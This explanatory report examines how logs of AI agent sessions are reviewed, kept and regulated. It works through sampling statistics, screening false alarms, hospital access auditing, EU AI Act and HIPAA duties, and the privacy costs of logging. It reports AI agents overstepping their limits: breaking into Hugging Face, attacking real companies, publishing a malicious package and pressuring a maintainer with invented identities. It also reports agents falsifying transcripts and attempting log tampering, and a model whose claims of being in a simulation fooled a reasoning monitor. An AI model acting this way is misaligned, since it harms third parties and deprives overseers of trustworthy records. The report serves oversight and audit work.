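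The copy of the board is less certain to be accurate. The agents gained administrator rights on the package server on 13 July and again on 19 July, so they could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely because they saw only failed attempts and little reason for the agents to do it.

OpenAI's account of the tampering is hard to reconcile with theirs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports agree if this means that nobody rewrote stored entries. But if it means that graders and monitors always saw true results, the 96 transcripts contradict it, unless those systems read a different log. OpenAI doesn't specify which log it means.

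### How independent the review was

Reviewers are not fully independent when a company sets the terms of their access. OpenAI kept the records, chose the period under review and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed that report to include 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

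Some of the most important questions were outside the investigation's scope. The investigators were not asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation, or to examine the attack on OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the decision of 27 June. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike check key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

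Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report like theirs could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgement while drafting and agreeing on redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about US$400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

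Their coverage test is the best evidence in their favour. It showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was missing most of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. But both records in the test came from OpenAI. If reviewers had also had full access to Hugging Face's logs, they could have checked the agents' actions there against a record that OpenAI didn't control.

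### What the records could answer

| Question | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face? | Answered | Both companies' investigations turned up the same credentials, server name and storage account |
| Which agent wrote a given message? | Answered for nearly all | Wijk and colleagues identified a likely writer for 99 of 100 sampled messages |
| Did agents know the attack was outside their task? | Answered for many | They said so in their recorded reasoning |
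| When did each action happen? | Answered in part | Most estimates are probably close, but some may be hours off |
| Which agents read which messages? | Answered in part | The data cover only messages that agents clearly reacted to |
| Are the transcripts accurate? | Answered in part | At least 96 contain falsified tool calls, and others may have gone unnoticed |
| What did OpenAI's staff know before 20 July? | Answered in part | OpenAI gives the dates of the alerts, but not the reasons for the advice on 27 June |
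| Did agents change the board before OpenAI copied it? | Not answered | They had the access to do so, but the investigators found no successful change |
| Did other agents take part without using the board? | Not answered | OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name |
| Why did so many agents stop at once on 12 July? | Not answered | The investigators don't know, and OpenAI's report doesn't explain it |

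## What reviewers can detect

Most of the records later used to explain the Hugging Face break-in already existed during it. OpenAI's responders had read some of the earlier ones on 27 June and let the run continue. A log helps only if a reviewer finds the right entries and understands them. This involves four tasks. The table applies them to the week after Dana's letter, when a colleague complains that people know her salary.

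| Task | Question | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Is something wrong? | The colleague complains |
| Finding the step | Where did it go wrong? | The 09:00 search put three payroll lines in the agent's context |
| Explaining | Why did it happen? | The search index may have ignored the payroll sheet's permissions, or Dana may have asked for the figures |
| Confirming | Did anything else happen? | Other sessions may also have received payroll text |

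The colleague noticed the problem without any log. A reviewer needs a detailed record of one session to find the step, and also needs Dana's request and the access rules to explain it. Confirming that nothing else happened is much harder, because the reviewer has to search every session and know how often the search would miss a case.

### "Everything is logged, so misuse will be noticed"

Even if a log is complete, this argument depends on four further premises:

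1. A person or program reads the log of the session in question.
2. They read the part that contains the misuse.
3. They recognise it as misuse.
4. They do so early enough to limit the harm.

The first premise can fail without anyone intending it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off safety filters from May 2025 to April 2026 for about 50,000 people who rated or tested Anthropic's models. The setting also switched off logging of flagged exchanges, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The raw transcripts still existed, but reviewers received no alerts about any of the 133 million exchanges.

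Reviewers read different parts of a log depending on what they are looking for, so the first step in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is to define the purpose. In the paper's example, the researchers checked that a test had worked as intended by reading logs of agents attempting 40 hacking challenges. A reviewer with that purpose would look for broken tools and unclear instructions, and could easily miss an agent that solved a challenge in a forbidden way. Similarly, if Dana's company reviewed only outgoing email, it would miss a salary that the agent had mentioned in a message to Dana.

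Misuse is hard to recognize because it can look like ordinary work. The denial at 09:01 could reflect either a clumsy plan or an attempt to steal data. As for the fourth premise, a weekly review would find a salary in the customer's email days after the customer had read it. The company could still warn the colleague and correct the index, but it couldn't take the email back.

### Reading a random sample

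Suppose that Dana's company has 10,000 agent sessions a month, that five of them contain misuse, and that a reviewer reads 500 chosen at random. Each bad session has a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent

If the reviewer recognises the misuse in only 60 per cent of the bad sessions they read, the chance of catching any given bad session falls to 3 per cent, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 14 per cent.

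| Sessions read | Chance of including a bad session | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 67% | 47% |
| 5,000 | 97% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% |

A reviewer who read all 10,000 sessions would almost certainly notice that something was wrong, but would have only about an 8 per cent chance (0.6⁵) of recognising all five cases.

Finding no misuse in a sample also does not rule out misuse during the month. If a reviewer who recognises all misuse found none in 500 sessions, the company could say with 95 per cent confidence that the month had no more than about 58 bad sessions. If the reviewer recognised only 60 per cent of bad sessions, the limit would rise to about 98.

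The company can improve its chances by choosing which sessions to read. If all five bad sessions were among the 1,000 in which an agent sent outside email, reading a random half of those 1,000 would give the company a 97 per cent chance of reading at least one bad session. This approach finds only the kinds of misuse the company thought of in advance, so it makes sense to keep part of the sample random.

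### Screening programs and false alarms

A program can read all 10,000 sessions and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones:

- True alarms: 90 per cent of 5, or 4.5 on average
- False alarms: 1 per cent of 9,995, or about 100

The reviewer gets about 104 alarms, of which four or five, or about 4 per cent, are real. The share is this low because bad sessions are so rare. Someone who knew only that the program catches 90 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones might expect nearly every alarm to be real. If 500 of the 10,000 sessions were bad, the same program would raise about 545 alarms, and 83 per cent would be real.

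The program is still a large improvement. If the reviewer reads all 104 flagged sessions and recognises 60 per cent of the bad ones, they have a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one, compared with 14 per cent if they read five times as many sessions at random. The program helps less with the task of confirming, because it has a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one of the five bad sessions. These figures also assume that it misses each session independently, which may be wrong if all five used the same method.

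False alarms matter most when reviewers are short of time. If Dana's company could read only 50 of the 104 alarms, it would see about two of the bad sessions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about 14 alarms, and the company could read them all. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, using a theoretical model of a regulator and a firm. In their model, when people have little capacity to review what an AI system flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as the detection rate, and a partial investment in AI monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterring violations.

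The right balance between missed events and false alarms depends on how long an alarm takes to check. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Because such events are rare and a person can quickly confirm one, the paper advises designing the search to miss as few as possible. Reviewers would need much more time to follow that advice for a suspicion such as "the payroll snippet influenced the email", which might take hours to settle.

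### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could find the cause of a known failure. They collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, three experts identified the agent responsible and its decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

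Even the experts found this hard. They spent 84 hours on the logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their annotations. They settled those cases by discussion, so the answers used to score the model depended partly on their judgement.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then used three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly judging which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

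| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

When the model read the whole log at once, it was better able to compare the agents but worse than guessing at finding the step where the error occurred. Even the best method for finding the step barely beat guessing. Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, and it was close to zero for all three methods on logs of 93 to 130 steps. An approximate answer was easier to get. On one mature system, the model came within five steps of the error in 43 per cent of cases by reading the whole log, which could save a human reviewer a good deal of reading.

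The results were more useful in aggregate. On the same system, all three methods identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failures, and the experts agreed. A company could therefore use these methods to decide which of its agents to repair first, but not which agent was to blame for a particular leak.

Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, but two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not consistently outperform it in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The 2026 test by Nian, Cao and colleagues also shows no clear progress, even with the agents' names included.

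The study's findings apply only partly to audits, for two reasons. The model was told that every run had failed, so the study didn't test whether it could detect that something was wrong. An agent that leaks a salary may still complete its task, so no failure would prompt anyone to look. The definition of a decisive error also favours the earliest mistake. If Dana's email had contained the salary, that mistake might be the agent's overly broad search at 09:00, but the company might care more about the agent's decision to include the figure, or about Lee's approval.

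### What log reading found in tests of agents

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, usually report only whether an agent passed or failed, so an agent that fails because of a typing error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a team's work. Researchers who test agents have therefore begun to read the logs as well.

Kapoor and colleagues (2025) analysed the logs of 2,184 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents on many benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues cite several of the findings. Some web-browsing agents looked for the benchmark's own data on Hugging Face instead of doing the task. Agents in customer-service tests refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Other agents did useful intermediate work, such as writing their own tests, that the score did not reflect. Kapoor also co-wrote the Kirgis paper, so the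 two papers are not independent evidence for the value of reading logs.

Kirgis and colleagues added a case study of τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under a written policy. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They looked through logs from 13 models for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that more capable agents failed more often.
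2. From these they developed written criteria for a flawed task.
3. They gave two language models the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the score, and asked whether the answer deserved to pass.
4. They checked each task by hand.

Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the share that an agent could be expected to solve in five out of five attempts rose from an average of 20.8 to 40 per cent. The two averages imply a success rate of under 2 per cent on the flawed tasks. The search began with tasks that agents nearly always failed, so removing the flawed ones was bound to raise the score. The check by hand and another group's independent discovery of many of the same flaws are stronger evidence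 that the tasks were flawed.

The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Critics object that this replaces one unreliable test with another, because a language model reads the logs and somebody then has to check the model. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also recommend comparing the model's labels with those of human readers, on logs that weren't used to write the criteria. That comparison gives a company the recognition rate it needs for the calculation above. The objection is stronger for rare misuse, because a company with five bad sessions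 a month has few examples for testing the model.

### Why a hospital employee opened a record

Hospitals' electronic record systems log every access to a patient's file, which produces more entries than compliance officers can monitor, according to a talk announcement in MedCity News (2014).

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, point out that an access log shows who opened a patient's record but not why. They look for the reason in other hospital data. If a patient had an appointment with a doctor, for example, that explains why the doctor opened her record. In *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2013), they added the patient's diagnosis. A cancer diagnosis could explain why a cancer specialist opened the record of a patient who had no appointment. The system filters out the accesses it can explain, and a compliance officer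 reviews the rest by hand.

Filtering by explanation reverses the usual screening method. Many hospitals search for accesses that fit a pattern of misuse, such as an employee opening the file of a relative or co-worker. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that such rules seem logical, but that there had been little scientific study of whether they identify inappropriate behaviour. Filtering by explanation can catch types of misuse that nobody has described in advance, because it flags any access that lacks an explanation.

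Internet2's project summary *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) claims that the method filters out 95 to 99 per cent of accesses. This is a commercial claim, since the summary lists Fabbri as the contact and promotes Maize Analytics, a company that grew out of the work. The figure describes workload, not accuracy. In a hospital with a million accesses a month, people would still have to examine between 10,000 and 50,000.

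The filter makes errors in both directions. A doctor who treats Alice may open her file out of curiosity about an unrelated illness, and the filter will count that access as explained because of the appointment. A nurse who covers for a sick colleague may open the file for a good reason that nobody entered in the database, and the filter will count that access as unexplained.

Dana's company could apply the same idea to its agents, since each session starts with a task. Writing to a customer explains why the agent read that customer's records, but not why it received three lines of the payroll sheet. If the search tool had logged what it returned, an explanation filter would flag those lines even though no rule was broken and no request was denied. However, an agent's task is often vague. "Find background material" could explain reading almost any document, so a filter based on it would let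 most accesses through.

### When people know that somebody audits

The calculations so far treat the number of bad sessions as fixed, but people who know about audits may change what they do. In a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans and Holden (2026) find that more frequent audits deter some violations but lead violators to conceal the rest better. This finding comes from economic theory, not from measurements of how employees or agents behave.

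An example with invented numbers shows how both effects can occur together. A company chooses how many sessions to audit. Two groups of 100 employees each might use an agent to get forbidden data, which are worth 20 points to each employee in the first group and 100 to each in the second. An employee who is caught loses 500 points. An audit always detects an unconcealed violation, but an employee can give up 30 points to conceal it, which lowers the chance that an audit detects it to one in five.

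| | Audit of 2% of sessions | Audit of 10% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| First group, open violation | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| First group, concealed violation | 20 − 30 − 2 = −12 | 20 − 30 − 10 = −20 |
| Second group, open violation | 100 − 10 = 90 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Second group, concealed violation | 100 − 30 − 2 = 68 | 100 − 30 − 10 = 60 |

With an audit rate of 2 per cent, everyone in both groups does best by violating the rule openly. At 10 per cent, the first group stops, and the second continues but conceals its violations. Total violations fall from 200 to 100.

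The company would probably overestimate its success. At first it finds 2 per cent of 200 violations, which is four, and correctly estimates the total at 200. After the change it audits 10 per cent of the 100 concealed violations and recognises a fifth of those, so it finds two. If it assumes that its audits still detect everything, it will estimate that only 20 remain. To avoid this mistake, it would have to remeasure its recognition rate after every change in the audit, for example by planting test cases that resemble concealed violations.

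In this example, more audits are still worthwhile because they halve the number of violations. The company could also make each audit better at recognising concealment, which would reduce the incentive to conceal. The example assumes that employees know how often the company audits and weigh the consequences, which fits a deliberate data thief better than a careless clerk.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

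In July 2026, two organisations discovered that agents in their hacking tests had acted against real targets. One found out by rereading old transcripts and the other from an alert.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review prompted by OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 runs. Its Claude models had been looking for a hidden string in a simulated network and had been told they had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

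According to the July account, the earliest of these incidents happened in April. The evidence had been in the transcripts since then, and once someone had a reason to look, they found it within two days. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, so a random sample of 500 would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including one.

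Reading only part of a transcript would not have been enough either. In one run, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target without success. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded the email addresses of the company's users and deleted an account, all within the last eighth of the transcript. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, so a daily review would have come too late to prevent that.

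Anthropic's first search, in July, also missed a case. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reported that the company disclosed the case in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out the break-in in January, making it the earliest known, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

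The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At one minute each, one person would have needed about 85 years of full-time work to read them, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much better evidence than the July search, but finding four out of four is a weak test of a search method. A method that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. The first scan could have missed an incident that left no address in the transcript.

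Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as mainly operational failures, in which the models believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said. It had since rerun the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5, the model that published the package, often acted much the same when the signs of a real target were clearer, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The transcripts were the same in both months, so the harmful steps had been much easier to find than to explain.

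Recorded reasoning can also mislead a program that reads it. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reviews the models' reasoning after a run. It caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. But Anthropic's monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

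### The UK AI Security Institute's alert

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found its incident much sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on the morning of 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the test runs and isolated the machines.

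The hour is the time AISI took to respond after the alert. The agents had begun acting on 25 July, up to three days before the alert. By then, one agent had invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who still refused the code. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring raised the alert because it detected Tor. An agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might not have triggered it, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

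| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known activity | January 2026 | 25 July 2026 |
| Reason for looking | Another company's disclosure | An alert about unusual traffic |
| Time until it stopped the tests | The day the review began | Within an hour of the alert |
| Runs in the first review | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs with harmful or unauthorised actions | 7, including 1 that the first review missed | 10 |

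AISI's alert concerned one agent, and staff found the other cases only when they reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. They found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. A set of 122 runs is small enough for people to examine closely, which makes it easier to be confident that nothing else happened in that test. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar actions. Both accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, and AISI was still working out the scope of its own METR review when it published the report.

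## Legal duties to keep logs, and the privacy cost of keeping them

Anthropic was able to discover its January break-in the following August because it still had transcripts from seven months earlier. The European Union's AI Act requires logs for some AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but its logging rules don't apply yet. US health law has long required hospitals to record activity in their computer systems, but leaves most of the details to the hospitals.

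### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it at work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the provider must build a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

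For most systems, Article 12 does not list the events or fields to log. *Record-Keeping*, from the appliedAI Institute, suggests that an inference log, with an entry for each input the model processes, can serve all three purposes. For an agent, this log would cover the model calls but could omit the gateway's decisions between them.

Article 12 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The log of such a system must contain at least:

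- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

If a camera system compares 50,000 faces with a watch list and finds three matches, the minimum log contains those three faces. The log doesn't store the faces of the other 49,997 people, but they also can't learn from it that the system scanned them.

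In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes which new date applies to which systems.

| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
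| Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Machinery is now outside the full high-risk regime. The European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the articles it must carry over, which include Article 12 (as part of a larger group) and the provider's duty to keep logs, but not the deployer's duty to keep them.

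Dana's letter-writing agent would probably not count as high-risk, but it probably would if the company used it to rank job applicants. Even then, the logging duties would not apply if the vendor had put the applicant-ranking version on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* describes the providers' duty as covering the logs they control, and *Article 26* limits the deployers' duty in the same way. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

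The duty covers logs that the high-risk system itself generates. If Dana's company had bought its gateway separately, it could argue that the gateway was not part of the system, so the six-month minimum did not cover the gateway's record of denials. Article 12 doesn't mention reads, denied requests or protection against alteration. A denial might still count as an event relevant to identifying a risk, but a provider would have to decide that for itself.

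In July, the EU's AI Office gained the further power to order an operator under its supervision to retain all the data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. It can fine an operator that disobeys. Such an order could stop a routine deletion, but it wouldn't help if the operator had already deleted the log or never kept one.

### Audit rules for US health data

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patient data held by hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. Under eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, these organizations must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems" containing electronic health data. The rule doesn't specify which events or fields to record, or how long to keep the records. A separate rule requires HIPAA documentation to be kept for six years but doesn't mention audit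 logs by name.

"Activity" could reasonably include both reads and refused requests, but the rule names neither. It also requires someone to "regularly review records of information system activity", such as audit logs and access reports, as quoted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*.

The access rule covers software programs as well as people, so a hospital has to decide which records an agent may open. It's less clear whether every agent needs its own unique name or number, because that requirement applies to "user identity". If several agents share an account, the hospital's log has the same defect as the "svc-agents" entry for Dana's email.

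The integrity rule protects health data from improper alteration and doesn't mention logs. But an agent's log that contains patients' details is itself health data, so the rule would cover it. A hospital that logs only event codes wouldn't have to protect its log under this rule.

These rules date from 2003. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has delayed the final version of a planned overhaul from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

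### What a patient can find out

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.528 Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020) gives patients a separate right to an account of who received their data during the previous six years. For each disclosure, the hospital must normally give the date, the recipient, a brief description of the data and the purpose. It has 60 days to reply and can extend this once by 30 days.

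The right has nine exceptions. The hospital doesn't have to list disclosures:

- for treatment, payment or health care operations
- to the patient
- incidental to a permitted use or disclosure
- that the patient authorised
- for the hospital's directory, or to people involved in the patient's care
- for national security or intelligence
- to prisons or police with custody of the patient
- as part of a limited data set, which lacks most direct identifiers
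- from before the hospital had to comply with the rule

The first exception excludes most everyday sharing from the account. HHS's *Right to an Accounting of Disclosures* confirms that hospitals don't have to document what they use or disclose for the purposes it covers. The account also doesn't cover an employee who looks at a neighbour's file, because a disclosure means a release outside the organisation.

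Suppose Dana worked for a hospital, and her agent read 40 patient records and wrote to a patient. Reading the records would be an internal use, so it would not appear in the 40 patients' accounts of disclosures. The hospital would not normally have to list sending the records to a model provider working on its behalf, because that falls under health care operations. It would not have to list the letter either, because the letter went to the patient herself. If the letter mentioned another patient's diagnosis by mistake, that disclosure would belong in the other patient's account, but the hospital could list it only if somebody had noticed it.

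In 2009, Congress voted to end the exception for treatment, payment and operations where a disclosure goes through an electronic health record. HHS went further with a proposal in the Federal Register (2011). Patients would have received an access report naming everyone, including staff, who had opened their electronic records in the past three years, with the date and time of each access. HHS argued that the burden would be modest because the existing security rule already required hospitals to collect this information.

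Many respondents to an earlier HHS consultation disagreed about the burden. Of roughly 170 comments, more than 120 warned of substantial costs and more than 80 expected little or no benefit to patients. Over 90 organisations had received fewer than 20 requests for an account since 2003, and almost 30 had received none. The small number of requests is weak evidence that patients don't care who reads their records. Some organisations reported that patients had withdrawn their requests after learning that the account would omit improper access by staff, which was what they wanted to know about.

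The 2020 edition of the rule still contains the exception and lists its latest amendment as 2002, so the proposal had not taken effect nine years later.

### NIST, ISO and the Model Context Protocol

The most detailed requirements are in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that NIST writes and US federal agencies must follow. Each agency chooses which types of event to log. Every entry must record what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the people or objects involved. If an agency chooses to log file openings, each entry will therefore show whether the attempt succeeded or was denied. Otherwise, the log will include neither successful nor denied attempts. The catalogue also requires agencies to protect the log from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. One optional control limits the personal data in each entry to what a privacy assessment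 has found necessary.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been preparing a logging standard for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, but had not finished it by May 2026. Without such a standard, companies preparing for Article 12 have to decide for themselves which events and fields are enough.

The Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect agents to tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in the protocol's public repositories. The protocol's November 2025 specification recommends that the client, which is the agent's side of the connection, log tool usage for audit purposes and show the user a tool's inputs before calling it. The specification requires the tool's server to validate inputs and control access, and forbids it to put credentials or personal information in the log messages it sends to clients. A client that followed the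 recommendation and logged the full arguments of Dana's customer query might therefore store a name that the server couldn't include in those messages.

| Requirement | Denied attempts | Reads | Protection against alteration | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general rule | Not named | Not named | Not named | At least six months |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Not named | The database checked and the inputs that matched | Not named | At least six months |
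| HIPAA audit controls | Not named | Not named | Only if the log contains health data | None set |
| HIPAA account of disclosures | No | Only some disclosures to outsiders | Not named | Six years back |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Yes, for the events an agency logs | If the agency chooses them | Yes | The agency decides |
| Model Context Protocol | Not named | Tool use in general, as a recommendation | Not named | None set |

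A company could therefore comply with the general AI Act rule or the HIPAA audit rule and still be unable to show that its agent had requested the payroll sheet.

### What a full log copies

A log complete enough to answer every question about Dana's session would contain the text that the company wanted to protect. If the harness saves the whole context before each model call, it saves the 40 customer rows twice and the three payroll lines four times, once before each of the calls that led to the payroll request, the database query, the email and the agent's closing message. Only the finance department may open the payroll sheet, but any developer who can read the log can read part of that sheet.

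Passwords and access tokens recorded from tool calls are a more urgent risk, because anyone who steals the log can use them until the company cancels them. The log needs only an identifier for each credential, so that a reviewer can tell which one the agent used.

The model's recorded reasoning was essential for understanding the Hugging Face break-in, but it causes a different problem because it can contain guesses about people. If Dana's agent had reasoned that she "seems to want her colleague's salary", the company would be storing an accusation that might be false and that Dana had never seen.

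### Four ways to keep the content

A company can reduce these risks by storing less. There are four common designs:

- Full content: the log contains every argument, result and message.
- Metadata only: the log contains the time, user, agent, tool, file name, number of rows, recipient and verdict, but no text. Microsoft's Copilot audit record, which leaves out the prompt and response, is close to this design.
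- Redacted content: before the harness writes an entry, a filter replaces personal details with labels such as "[SALARY]".
- Hashes: the log contains the metadata and a hash of each text. The texts themselves stay in other systems, such as the mail server and the archive of old spreadsheets.

The table applies the four designs to the colleague's complaint that people know her salary.

| Can a reviewer find out... | Full content | Metadata only | Redacted content | Hashes |
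|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether the agent asked for the payroll sheet? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the filter masks the file name | Yes |
| whose salaries the search returned? | Yes | Only with line numbers and an old copy of the sheet | No | Yes, while an old copy of the sheet survives |
| whether the email contained a salary? | Yes | No | Yes, but not whose | Yes, while a copy of the email survives |
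| whether the customer got the text that Lee approved? | Yes | No | Not if only a masked detail changed | Yes, even after the text is gone |
| whether a search result contained a hidden instruction? | Yes | No | Usually | Only while a copy of the result survives |

Even metadata can reveal sensitive information. Examples include a file name containing "dismissal letter" and an employee's name, or a search for someone's salary. The company may have to restrict access to these fields too.

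Redaction removes only the details that the filter catches. Suppose each of the 40 customer rows contains a name, an address and a phone number, and the filter catches 99 per cent of these 120 details. It would miss an average of 1.2 per session. With 10,000 similar sessions a month, about 12,000 details would remain in the log while the company believed it had removed them. The filter can also remove too much, and nobody can recover the deleted text if the log holds the only copy.

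A hash can reveal the value it is meant to hide when there are few possible values. A salary in whole dollars between 20,000 and 200,000 has 180,001 possible values, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. A thief who had a salary's hash could try each value until one matched. A keyed hash prevents this because its result depends on a secret key as well as the text. The company should store the key separately from the log and use a different key for each session.

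Separate storage also makes deletion easier. A company that has to erase a customer's details from a hash-chained log of full content must break the chain or allow exceptions, as the Agent Audit Trail draft does. If the log contains only keyed hashes, the company can delete the text from the other system and destroy the session's key. Without the key, nobody can test guesses about the deleted text against the log. A reviewer can still verify the chain and see that the approved and sent emails have the same hash.

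In Dana's case, hashes with line numbers would be enough if the mail server and the spreadsheet archive kept their copies for a week. They would work poorly for an agent that reads web pages, because the company doesn't control the original pages, and one with a hidden instruction may change within minutes.

### Who may read the log

A log with content from several departments needs access rules at least as strict as those of its most sensitive source. Most tasks don't require the content. A developer who wants to know why the 09:02 query was slow needs only the duration and the number of rows. Dana's company could give developers the metadata and require the approval of two people, for example from security and human resources, before anyone opens the text of a session.

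It also needs a log of who reads the log, because an investigator who opens Dana's session to find out who saw the colleague's salary also sees the salary. In a hospital, HIPAA's audit rule supports this, because it covers any system that contains electronic health data, including a log with patient details. The log of readers needs only the reader's name, the session, the time and the reason, so it is much smaller and less sensitive than the main log. A different administrator should manage it so that readers can't delete the record of their own access.

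Programs that screen logs also have access to their contents. If a company sends its transcripts to an outside language model for review, the model's provider receives all the personal data in them. An instruction hidden in a transcript could also mislead the model that reviews it.

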